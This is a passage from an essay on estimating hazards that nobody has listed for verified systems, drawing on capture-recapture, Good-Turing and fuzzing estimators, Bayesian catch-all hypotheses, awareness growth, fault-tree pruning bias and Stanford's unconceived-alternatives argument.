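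Three out of five is also very little evidence about anyone's catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%, so the number of unseen errors could be anywhere from about one to about 50. The estimate also depends on how the errors are classified. The floating-point problem arguably did not affect the mathematical condition that later proofs rely on, and excluding that problem lowers the simple estimate from six unseen errors to three.

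Extrapolating to the 2,737 specifications that nobody reviewed by hand is more straightforward. They have about the same mix of easy and hard exercises as the 300. If errors that leave the two versions in agreement are equally common among them, they contain about 80 more that a reviewer would catch, plus any that a reviewer would miss.

### Trials on requirements documents

The idea of applying this to software goes back to 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial errors in a program before testing it. If testers find 16 of 20 planted errors, they have presumably found about 80% of the real ones. Critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. A more basic problem for unconceived hazards is that somebody has to think of an error to plant it.

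Researchers at Bell Labs first applied capture-recapture to requirements and design inspections in the early 1990s. They did not know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, had a better check on such estimates. In two experiments at a NASA centre, groups of 12 and 13 professionals had inspected requirements documents for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite ground software. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which people had found while writing it or later in development and put back for the experiment. Briand and colleagues combined the individual results into every possible team of two, three or more. For teams of two, the simple formula was typically 45%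 too low, and a version of it for teams of three was 34% too low. The real shortfall may be larger, since the known defects exclude any that nobody ever found.

They concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. They also tried scaling the estimates up to correct for the usual shortfall. The same correction would put the AUXSPEC total at about 36 errors, with 22 unseen. For teams of two, the scaling roughly tripled the variance of the estimates, and the results for individual documents were often still far off.

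Even with Chapman's correction, estimates can be far too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors in 48 settings, with 30 defects in each document. They found the correction to be the best available guide to whether a document needed a second inspection. But its median estimate was never too high, and in the worst setting it was 93% too low. The largest underestimates came when the inspectors seldom found the same defects.

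Estimates can also be too high. Walia and Carver (2008) used requirements documents from a student project that contained the students' own defects in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

### Shared blind spots

Estimates are usually too low because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a specification contains 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each of two reviewers, working separately, finds 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 50 errors, and about 41 errors are on both. The formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The reviewers have found 59 different errors between them, so they would expect two more, but 41 remain.

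Now suppose neither reviewer can find any of the hard errors. Each finds 45 easy ones, about 40.5 of which are on both lists, so the estimated total is 50. Adding more reviewers who also miss the hard errors would not change the estimate, but it would make everyone more confident in it.

Close agreement between reviewers is therefore ambiguous. In another part of the AUXSPEC study, two authors each reviewed 60 specifications written by the team's trained models, including 20 that both reviewed. They agreed on all 20 and found the same two errors, so the formula gives a total of two errors, with none left to find. The errors may have been easy to spot, but the reviewers used the same checklist, and they would have agreed just as well if it had caused both to miss the same errors.

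Searchers who specialize in different kinds of error find fewer of the same ones, which raises the estimate. The estimate also rises when two people describe one error so differently that it is counted as two. Briand and colleagues had two people merge the inspectors' lists to prevent this. An assessor who knows only the three counts cannot tell whether a small overlap means that many errors remain or that the searchers were looking for different things.

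### Kinds that have appeared once

The other method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind never seen before. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented it during their wartime work on the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a hypothetical company sells a drug pump with verified control software, and in two years it receives 40 incident reports that it traces to gaps in the specification. Five kinds of incident account for 36 of the reports: 14 involve mixed-up units, nine a battery change during a dose, seven air in the line, four a power cut during an update, and two a clock change. The other four reports are each the only one of their kind: a nurse pressing two keys at once, interference from a scanner, a pump lying on its side, and a drug bag changed in the wrong order.

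Of the 40 reports, 36 share their kind with at least one other report, and the other four are each the only report of their kind. If one report is picked at random and set aside, the chance that its kind is missing from the other 39 is therefore 4 in 40, or 10%. The next report should have about the same chance of being a new kind. In general, if s kinds have appeared exactly once in n reports, the estimated chance of a new kind is s/n.

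If a kind of incident makes up a share p of all reports, the chance that it is missing from n reports and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n reports is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the first expression. Adding over all kinds gives the formula. The sum includes kinds that nobody has seen or imagined, and nobody has to list or count them.

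The company can expect about two reports of new kinds of error in the next year if reports keep arriving at the same rate. It cannot tell how many new kinds exist, since the 10% could belong to a single kind or to a thousand very rare ones. It also cannot tell from this figure how serious they would be.

The result also depends on what counts as a kind. If the company files the pump on its side and the wrongly changed bag together under "unusual handling", only two kinds have appeared exactly once, and the estimate falls to 5%. The merger has a larger effect on the estimated number of unseen kinds. Ecologists often estimate this number with a formula by Anne Chao, which squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. The formula gives eight unseen kinds under the original classification and one after the merger. An assessor who uses these methods avoids choosing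 a reference class of systems but still has to classify incidents, and that choice can matter just as much.

### Testing as species discovery

Fuzzing produces enough data for such estimates to be fairly precise. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each automatically generated input as an animal and each path it takes through the program as a species. The first input to expose an error also counts as a discovery, so the chance that the next input exposes an error is at most the chance that it discovers anything new. If ten paths have each appeared once in 100 million inputs, the chance of a discovery is about 10⁻⁷. In tests on six security-critical programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimators had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

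Later work exposed two problems. One is that discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which the observed items are small blocks of code, and one input can reach many of them. After 99 inputs, four blocks have appeared only once, so the estimate is 4%. The hundredth input follows a long, unfamiliar route and raises the number of such blocks to 1,021, which gives an impossible probability of 1,021%. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. The same correction makes sense for accidents, since a single accident can reveal several hazards.

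The other problem is that the sampling can change during a run. Many fuzzers use earlier results to steer towards unexplored code, so the chance of hitting a particular error rises as the run goes on. Böhme used a fuzzer of this type in the first trial and still reported good results. Three years later, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusted those estimators might stop a run that needed to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk.

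Conditions also change outside the laboratory. If the pump company starts selling to ambulance services, its 40 reports from hospital wards are a poor guide to what will happen in a moving vehicle. Like the adaptive fuzzer, attackers concentrate on places where someone has recently found a weakness. Vanhoef and Piessens did this when they returned to the repaired Wi-Fi standard and found ways around the repair.

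The accuracy of the estimates is hard to measure because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, proposed testing 12 estimators on artificial programs for which that amount is known. Measuring accuracy is even harder for specifications because there is no agreed list of everything a specification should contain.

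Even an accurate estimate applies only to the inputs a fuzzer generates and the failures it can detect. Böhme limits the guarantee to "detectable" vulnerabilities.

### Which hazards could a search have found?

These methods can work even for hazards nobody has thought of. Capture-recapture is designed to estimate how many hazards every search missed, but it can include only those the searches had some chance of finding.

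Suppose two teams separately list the hazards of a new system. One names 30 and the other 25, with 15 on both lists. The formula gives an estimated total of 50. The teams have named 40 of these, which leaves ten unconceived hazards. The estimate includes those ten because similar teams could have thought of them but happened not to.

The Wi-Fi attack may have been a hazard of this sort, since another team might well have asked what happens when the third message arrives twice. But the old constant-time definition for cryptographic code did not count leaks through speculative execution as errors. A hundred audits against that definition could have produced nearly identical lists, leading to an estimate that almost nothing was left to find.

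Good-Turing estimation can also cover hazards nobody has imagined when the data come from operation, because those hazards can still cause incidents. The pump company's 10% includes hazards that no analyst would have listed, provided that they already cause incidents at a steady rate and that someone notices and reports them. The theft of an encryption key, for example, may go unreported. A hazard that causes one incident in a million contributes almost nothing to the 10%, even if that incident would be catastrophic.

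The capture-recapture figure is most useful to a regulator as a rough minimum, as long as the searchers were looking for the same things. She can improve it by adding searchers with different backgrounds, such as people who attack systems for a living or operate them every day. If they find errors that everyone else missed, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Hazards that none of these people could have recognized add nothing to the estimate, so the probability of such hazards would have to be estimated another way.

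## Can "something nobody has thought of" be given a probability?

The most direct way to allow for hazards that no search could have found is to add "something else" to the list of possibilities and give it a probability. The philosopher Abner Shimony developed this idea in 1970. The added possibility, called the catch-all hypothesis, is that every hypothesis stated so far is false.

For a verified system, a regulator might use three hypotheses. The system is safe (S), or it has flaws that are all on her list of known kinds (K), or it has at least one flaw of a kind that nobody has listed (C, the catch-all). Exactly one of these must be true. When a test comes back clean, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the catch-all:

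P(C | clean) = P(clean | C) × P(C) / [P(clean | S) × P(S) + P(clean | K) × P(K) + P(clean | C) × P(C)]

The regulator can estimate P(clean | S) and P(clean | K), because she knows how a safe system behaves and what the listed flaws do. But P(clean | C) is the chance that a system passes the test when it has a flaw nobody has described. The catch-all doesn't specify what that flaw does, so this probability is undefined. Because it appears in the denominator of the formulas for S, K and C, all three results are undefined too.

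### What a clean test does to the catch-all

Suppose the regulator starts with probabilities of 0.90 for "safe", 0.09 for the known flaws and 0.01 for the catch-all. A safe system always passes the test, and a system with known flaws passes one time in a hundred. She can then try different values for the undefined probability:

| Chance of a clean test given the catch-all | Safe | Known flaws | Catch-all |
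|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.35% | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| 1 | 98.80% | 0.10% | 1.10% |

A clean test reduces the probability of the known flaws from 9% to about 0.1% in every row. The probability of the catch-all can end up anywhere from 0 to about 1.1%, and it rises if unlisted flaws would pass the test more than 91% of the time. The regulator gave the catch-all a probability of exactly 1% before the test, but now she can give only a range.

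High values seem more realistic for most tests, because engineers design tests to expose the flaws they know about. Tests of whether an eavesdropper could learn the Wi-Fi key would have passed, since the key stayed secret.

More testing doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of the unlisted flaws would fail the first test and the other half would pass every test of this type. The first clean result lowers the catch-all to 0.55%, but further clean results don't lower it any more, because the only flaws left are ones these tests can't detect.

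The starting value of 1% is just as hard to justify. If the regulator can only place it between 0.1% and 10%, and keeps "safe" ten times as probable as the known flaws, the upper limit rises to about 11% after a clean test.

### Barnard against Savage

Statisticians were arguing about this before Shimony wrote. In a 1962 exchange in *The “catch-all” factor*, the British statistician George Barnard put the problem to Leonard Savage, a leading defender of probability as degree of belief. Barnard said that probabilities have to add up to one, which requires a complete list of hypotheses. Since nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data, he preferred likelihoods, the probabilities of the data given each hypothesis, which don't have to add up to any particular total.

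Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of the data given "something else" would be "particularly vague", but he thought the probability of "something else" itself was usually very small. His example was the question "What is the melting point of californium?" This assumes that californium has a melting point, but it may not, perhaps because it turns directly into gas or softens gradually like glass. A scientist can still assume that there is a melting point and calculate probabilities for it without using either of the vague probabilities.

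Barnard was not satisfied. He asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that nobody knows.

Another statistician, Dennis Lindley, thought Barnard was making too much of this. He said that all probabilities are conditional, and that these are conditional on there being nothing new. He was content to reserve a probability of ε for other hypotheses. Mathematicians normally use ε for very small quantities, but Barnard pointed out that it could be anything up to 1, and added, "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley replied that he didn't care what the value was as long as it wasn't 1.

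Barnard's best argument was about comparing probabilities. Suppose he considers one set of alternatives and concludes that a penny has a one-third probability of being fair, then considers a different set for another penny and reaches the same probability. He saw no reason to treat the two pennies alike. Lindley answered that a third is a third and that he would bet on either at 2 to 1. Barnard said this made sense only if Lindley knew the condition was true. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is called off if the condition turns out to be false.

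For safety decisions, Barnard seems to have been right. Two systems might each have a 0.1% probability of a flaw, assuming their hazard lists are complete, even though one team spent two years on its list and the other an afternoon. A regulator should not treat these figures as equivalent. Conditional bets, which are called off if the condition fails, don't help her either, because an accident still does harm when its cause was missing from the list. During the same discussion, the statistician Egon Pearson said that people usually start out knowing their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

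### Comparing only the stated hypotheses

Wesley Salmon proposed giving up on the catch-all's probability altogether. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes his complaint about its "utter intractability" and his conclusion that, since the catch-all isn't a genuine hypothesis, scientists need not try to calculate its probability. They can compare the stated hypotheses with one another instead. Dividing Bayes' rule for S by Bayes' rule for K removes the shared denominator:

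P(S | clean) / P(K | clean) = [P(clean | S) / P(clean | K)] × [P(S) / P(K)]

In the example, "safe" was 10 times as probable as the known flaws before the test and is 1,000 times as probable after it. These ratios don't depend on any assumption about the catch-all.

Comparisons like this help scientists choose which of two theories to work on. They are less useful to a regulator whose rules limit the probability of failure. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the known flaws, the chance of some flaw could be 0.1% or 50%, depending on the probability given to the catch-all.

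An obvious compromise is to ignore the catch-all when it is very improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, show that this can go badly wrong. They imagine an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses determines how to fill the urn. If the first toss is heads, all the balls are labelled A except for one Z. If the first head comes on the second toss, all are labelled B except for one Z, and so on through the alphabet. Only if the first head comes on the 26th toss are all the balls labelled Z. (After 26 tails the process starts again.)

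The probability that the urn contains only Z balls is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose someone draws a ball at random and it is a Z. The A urn, which contains mostly A balls, would produce a Z only once in 10¹⁵ draws, while an urn of Z balls always would. The probability of the A urn therefore falls from one half to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10⁻⁷, apparently a slip.) Anyone who had ignored the three least likely urns, which together had a probability of only about one in ten million, would still calculate a probability of one half for the A urn.

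They give another example in which nobody has even stated the neglected theory. Suppose every photograph from space had shown the Earth as a tetrahedron. Before spaceflight, people might reasonably have given a round Earth a probability of 99.9999% and never thought of a tetrahedral one. With plausible figures, the photographs reduce the probability of a round Earth to about 0.1%. A calculation that ignores the tetrahedron leaves that probability at 99.999%.

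Fitelson and Thomason conclude that ignoring improbable or unknown theories is legitimate only if some theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably probable, or if it is certain that no omitted theory makes the evidence very probable.

A clean test meets the first condition, because a safe system was certain to pass. An accident may meet neither condition. Suppose the system opens a valve without a command, which has a chance of 10⁻⁹ if the system is safe and 10⁻⁶ if it has known flaws. With the starting probabilities used above and no catch-all, the regulator becomes 99% sure that a known flaw caused the accident. If she includes the catch-all and gives the accident a chance of 10⁻³ under it, she becomes 99% sure that the cause is something nobody had listed. If she gives it a chance of 10⁻⁶ instead, the probability of an unlisted cause is only 10%. The accident's probability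 under the catch-all, which is undefined, therefore matters most after a surprising accident, when the regulator most needs to know where to look.

Even after clean tests, the first condition keeps the estimate roughly accurate only for the large probability that the system is safe, and not for the small probability that it is flawed, which is the one regulators limit. After two independent clean tests, a regulator who ignores the catch-all puts the probability of a flaw at about 10⁻⁵. With the catch-all included, it could be as high as 1.1%, about 1,100 times the regulator's figure. Fitelson and Thomason note that what counts as "reasonably" probable depends on the purpose of the calculation, and checking a system against a safety limit of 10⁻⁴ is an unusually demanding purpose.

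### Adding a new hazard to the list

Sooner or later somebody thinks of a hazard that was missing from the list. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a new possibility, and ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no rule for it. If the listed hypotheses have a total probability of one, a new hypothesis must start at zero, and no evidence can raise its probability.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) extends the theory to deal with this, and illustrates the extension with a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The chance of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a dirty one. If she thought both equally likely at first, she should now think a dirty kitchen more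 than three million times as probable as a clean one.

But five positives would be surprising even for a dirty kitchen. She begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she gives this new hypothesis the same initial probability as the others, it is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. The old results support a hypothesis she hadn't thought of when she obtained them.

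Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" has two versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all hypothesis has probability τ and the evidence has probability x given the catch-all, but τ and x have no numerical values. A new hypothesis receives part of τ, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". The "silent" version leaves out the catch-all and makes every probability conditional on the truth being in the current list of hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend the silent version for everyday use and the vocal one when a new hypothesis arrives, because the vocal version shows how to work out what the old evidence implies for that hypothesis.

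The regulator could use this method for her hazard list. Without the catch-all, her starting probabilities are 90.9% for "safe" and 9.1% for the known flaws, and after the clean test they are 99.9% and 0.1%. Then a researcher discovers a new kind of flaw, such as a way to make a device reinstall an old key. The regulator decides she would have given this flaw 2% at the start if she had thought of it. The clean test is no evidence against it, since the test did not cover it. Her probabilities become 97.7% for "safe", 0.1% for the previously known flaws and 2.2% for the new one. "Safe" is still 1,000 times as probable as the previously known flaws, but the total probability of a flaw has risen from 0.1% to 2.3%.

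The result would be different if she had given the catch-all a definite 1%. If she then thought the new flaw had a 2% probability, she would have to admit that 1% was too low. If she thought it had a 0.4% probability, she would move that 0.4% out of the catch-all, leaving 0.6%, and the total probability of a flaw would stay the same.

Under this arrangement, every discovery uses up some of the reserve, so a regulator who has been surprised ten times has a smaller catch-all than one who has never been surprised. Most people would make it larger after ten surprises. Earman had a related worry, that later theories would get smaller and smaller initial probabilities until they had no real chance.

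Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by leaving τ without a value, so nobody can say how much of it remains. They suggest that a humble person could imagine it as very close to one. They accept that, as a result, their theory gives only probabilities that assume the truth is among the hypotheses being considered. For the regulator, this assumption is the one that Barnard and Pearson warned about.

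In *Bayesian learning*, De Heide (2021) doubts that a probability without a value makes sense. A definite but unknown τ limits how much probability a new hypothesis can take, but it is unclear whether a τ with no value sets any limit. De Heide also proves that open-minded Bayesianism loses an important guarantee. An ordinary Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will almost certainly come to make predictions that match it. An open-minded Bayesian may not, even after the true hypothesis has joined the list, because people can keep proposing new hypotheses that fit all the past data perfectly but predict the future badly.

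Accident investigators face a similar danger. After each incident, someone can describe a hazard that would have produced exactly that incident, and the hazard will always look well supported. De Heide's solution is to stop old evidence from counting for or against a new hypothesis, so that only later data can support it. This restores a version of the guarantee, but the food inspector could no longer count her five positive results as evidence that the strips were contaminated, and would have to test the strips themselves. That seems reasonable when another test is easy to run, but an accident investigator can't wait for another crash to provide new data.

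### Should the old ratios survive?

In both versions of the regulator's calculation, the new flaw left the ratio between "safe" and the older known flaws unchanged. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this as a general rule, known as "Reverse Bayesianism". Under this rule, when people become aware of something new, the ratios among their probabilities for the old possibilities should stay the same. The rule is attractive because discovering a new hazard isn't obviously evidence about how the old ones compare.

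The philosopher Anna Mahtani found a problem with it. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is either Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. "A tenant is singing" is now more probable than "Bob is singing". The two statements used to have the same ratio to "the landlord is singing", so you cannot keep both ratios.

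The same thing can happen with a hazard list. Before 2017, an assessor might have believed that a Wi-Fi packet number could repeat only if the counter was faulty. She would have given "a packet number repeats" and "the counter is faulty" the same probability, perhaps a tenth of her probability for a stolen password. The discovery of key reinstallation showed that a packet number can also repeat when the counter works, so the two can now have different probabilities. To apply the rule, she has to decide which of them keeps its one-to-ten ratio to the stolen password. Keeping it for the faulty counter seems sensible, but the rule doesn't require it.

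Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson give a different kind of counterexample. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less probable relative to their simply being good friends, although you had already considered both possibilities.

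This is a serious problem for incident investigations. Suppose an assessor thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against a drug pump having a software flaw. The pump then stops in the middle of a dose. She puts the chance of this at 20% if there is a flaw and 0.2% if there isn't, so the odds become 10 to 1 in favour of a flaw. A colleague points out that a scanner in the next room could have stopped the pump, which adds about two percentage points to the chance of a stop in either case. The chances are now 22% and 2.2%, and the odds fall to even. Adding one hazard to the list has changed the ratio between two existing hypotheses by a factor of ten.

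Defenders of the rule can reply that the assessor's hypotheses were too coarse. For Wenmackers and Romeijn, a hypothesis consists of the probabilities it assigns to the possible evidence, so "no flaw" becomes a different hypothesis when the chance of a stop under it changes. If she divides the cases more finely, "flaw and no interference" is still ten times as probable as "no flaw and no interference". The rule then holds, but she must first do the hard part, which is working out which hypotheses the new hazard affects. According to de Canson, several philosophers have concluded that whether the rule holds depends on how one represents the growth in awareness.

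Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, adds two counterexamples and concludes that the rule has exceptions, but argues that it can still be part of a general procedure for revising beliefs, because it makes the smallest change that the discovery requires. For hazard lists, this suggests keeping the old ratios by default, then checking whether the new hazard could explain any recorded incidents. The Wi-Fi flaw would have required little checking if nobody had recorded an incident that it might explain. In the pump case, most of the change in the probabilities comes from this check.

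### What evidence could bear on the catch-all?

Most philosophers who discuss awareness growth agree with Salmon that nobody has a principled way to assign a probability to the catch-all. They usually argue that people don't know what the catch-all contains, so they can't tell how it relates to their evidence and therefore can't give it a probability. De Canson disagrees, arguing that people can know something about the catch-all without knowing what it contains.

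Her main example is someone who has received a wrapped book and is wondering whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. The recipient has never heard of short stories. But if the friend who gave it loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think the book is probably something other than a novel or poems, without having any idea what. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may similarly expect the current ones to fail. (The philosopher Kyle Stanford has built a much fuller argument on the historical record.)

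De Canson also points out that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A person with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory". The same is true of hazard lists, where few assessors could defend a probability for "an employee sabotages the system" even though its meaning is clear.

De Canson's account of awareness growth fits hazard analysis well. Other philosophers distinguish between dividing a known possibility (the poems may be in prose or verse), noticing a feature that cuts across all of them (the book may be a hardback or a paperback) and discovering something outside the list (short stories). De Canson treats all three as drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that were already there. The recipient already believed that the book might be "something else" and can now split that into "short stories" and "something else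 still". The Wi-Fi attack shows why it is hard to separate dividing a known possibility from discovering a new one. Someone who had listed "a packet number repeats" could see the attack as a new way for a known hazard to arise, while someone who had listed only "the key leaks" would see it as entirely new.

On this view, the catch-all is also unavoidable. Under the standard rules, anyone who gives probabilities to "novel" and "poems" must also have one for "neither", whether or not they expect to learn more. Romanovskiy replies that the arguments for always including a catch-all fail. He also thinks that anyone who does include one should leave its probability, and the probability of the evidence given it, indefinite.

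De Canson's argument does help with the number that Barnard said nobody knows. Nobody designed a test for an unlisted flaw, so the regulator has some reason to think that a system with such a flaw would pass a targeted test with probability close to one. Tests that don't depend on anyone's ideas about what might go wrong, such as running the system on random inputs, are more likely to expose such flaws, so a clean result from them should reduce the catch-all's probability more. She also has some evidence about the initial value of that probability, including how many people searched for hazards, how different their backgrounds were and how much their lists overlapped.

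But in de Canson's examples, the evidence makes the catch-all more probable. A fondness for experimental literature and a history of failed theories are both reasons to expect something unexpected. A safety claim needs evidence that makes the catch-all less probable, and it must be strong enough to support a probability of 10⁻⁴ or less. Savage said that his method works if people can tell themselves "in good faith" that the catch-all is rather improbable. That may be easy for californium, but the designers of the Wi-Fi handshake could presumably have said the same in good faith.

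De Canson suggests that ranges of probability deserve more attention here. A range conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure, and the regulator could compare its upper end with her limit. She would still need to justify the upper end, probably with expert judgment.

### How people judge "all other problems"

Psychologists have tested how well people make this kind of judgment. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes and each cause into more specific ones. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start and had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems".

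One group saw the full tree and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the tree with three branches missing. The failures that the first group had assigned to those branches should then have gone to "all other problems", because leaving a cause such as a dead battery off the diagram doesn't make it less common.

People who were not mechanics assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" when they saw the full tree. When the starting system, the ignition system and mischief were missing, the figure should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. For another group, whose tree lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, it should have been 61.1% but was 22.7%. Most of the missing share went to the branches still visible.

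Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose by only about half as much as it should have. They could certainly have named an ignition fault if someone had asked, but they didn't take full account of causes they weren't shown.

Later studies found the same pattern, which psychologists call "pruning bias". *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

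How to correct the bias depends on its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't mention. They may be unsure where one branch ends and another begins, and so file a missing cause under a branch they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the story behind the tree was and had people generate causes themselves. Trust could be a particular problem with real hazard lists, because a regulator usually has good reason to think the analysts were competent.

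The experiments compared groups with each other and not with repair records, so they don't show that the people with the full tree were right. People tend to give a cause a higher total probability when it is split into more parts, so a tree with a hundred branches might make them underestimate how often the cause is something simple. The experiments do show that the estimate for "everything else" depends heavily on how the list is written.

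A correction factor based on these results may be too small for unconceived hazards. The mechanics' figure was roughly half of what it should have been, and the other groups' figures were about a third. A regulator who wrote down 1% for the catch-all could therefore raise it to 2% or 3%, which would put the upper limit after the clean test at about 2.2% or 3.3%. But the missing branches in these experiments were familiar causes, and the mechanics could partly correct for them from memory. The bias could easily be larger for hazards nobody has thought of, because nobody can recall them. No experiment of this design can measure that bias, because the experimenter has to know what is missing.

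*Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (Strigini, 1996) applies this kind of research to assessing safety-critical software. Strigini expects experts to be fairly good at spotting errors in an analysis, because they recognize the signs, but omissions are much harder to find. An expert who judges a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of other trees and of what turned out to be missing from them.

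Experts can learn to do this well only if they have seen many similar cases and found out which of their judgments were right. An engineer who assesses hazard lists may wait decades to learn that one was incomplete, or may never find out. Strigini therefore sees little basis for trusting an expert who says that a product will fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, because the expert would need experience of several products that had convincingly shown such a rate. He thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will fall short of its target, because that expert is more likely to have seen this happen.

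## Do past surprises show how likely the next one is?

An engineer may see only a few hazard lists fail in a career. Historians can study many more failures, and some philosophers think the history of science includes enough of them to draw a conclusion about what scientists today have missed. Risk analysts have gone further and made numerical estimates from past surprises.

### Stanford's argument

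Scientists often reason by elimination about things they cannot observe directly. They list the plausible explanations, find evidence against all but one, and accept the one that is left. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford argues that this is unreliable for fundamental theories, roughly as follows:

1. Scientists accept many fundamental theories by eliminating the alternatives.
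2. Elimination is reliable only if they have considered every plausible alternative.
3. In the past, scientists repeatedly accepted a theory this way without thinking of other theories that their evidence supported equally well and that later scientists came to prefer.
4. Present scientists are no better at thinking of every plausible theory.
5. So today's fundamental theories probably have equally plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of, and are probably false.

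One of Stanford's main cases is nineteenth-century research on heredity. He concludes that scientists should use their best fundamental theories to make predictions without believing that the theories are true.

The philosopher Samuel Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, restates the argument using the catch-all hypothesis. When evidence eliminates a theory, its probability passes to the theories that remain and to the catch-all. If nothing ever counts against the catch-all, the probability of the best theory cannot rise above

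P(best theory) / [P(best theory) + P(catch-all)].

If people have probably missed a theory as plausible as the best one they have, then the catch-all hypothesis, that the true theory is one nobody has thought of, should start with at least as much probability as the best theory. The best theory's starting probability can therefore be at most one half.

The regulator who gave "safe" 90% and the catch-all 1% could raise "safe" to at most 98.9%, because her tests could eliminate only the known flaws. If Stanford's argument applied to her in full, no amount of such testing could raise "safe" above 50%.

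### The same argument about hazard lists

Hazard analysts also reason by elimination. They list the ways a system could do harm, remove each one or make it improbable, and conclude that the system is safe. Applied to hazard lists, Stanford's argument would be that past analysts repeatedly left out serious hazards, present analysts are no better, and the current list is therefore probably incomplete.

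Some safety claims don't depend on elimination. Years of operation provide direct evidence about failures of every kind, listed or not. Some lists are complete for logical reasons, as when a proof covers every possible input. Stanford exempts cases where people can set out all the possibilities clearly.

But Ruhmkorff points out that a complete list may be too general to be useful. Human beings must have evolved in Africa, elsewhere, in both or in neither, but that list stopped helping as genetic data accumulated and researchers began comparing theories about how much each archaic population had contributed. Similarly, an analyst who divides the causes of harm into "hardware", "software", "people" and "surroundings" may have covered everything, but nobody can test a system against "surroundings" until someone names a more specific danger.

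The argument is in one way stronger for hazards than for theories. An unconceived theory seriously threatens an accepted one only if it is about as plausible, while an unconceived hazard can break a limit of 10⁻⁴ with just a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident. But engineers can often fix a newly discovered hazard and keep the rest of their analysis, whereas a new theory usually replaces the old one.

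The historical premise is hard to establish because historians have no surprise to record when a hazard list was complete. Suppose they find 20 accidents whose causes were missing from the hazard list. That would mean half the lists had a serious gap if analysts drew up 40 in that period, but only one in a thousand if they drew up 20,000. Ruhmkorff makes a related objection to Stanford, arguing that the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when these exist, not that such alternatives usually exist.

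### Do present analysts resemble past ones?

Stanford does not want to cast doubt on all of science, so he needs to identify the inferences that his argument undermines. Ruhmkorff doubts that he can. If people are bad at judging whether they have considered every plausible theory, they are also bad at judging which fields have this problem. A field that looks thoroughly explored may not be, since the scientists in Stanford's cases thought they had considered everything. It is also unclear how far the historical cases generalize. Modern genetics has little in common with nineteenth-century theories of heredity, so failures in that earlier research may not count against genetics any more than against chemistry.

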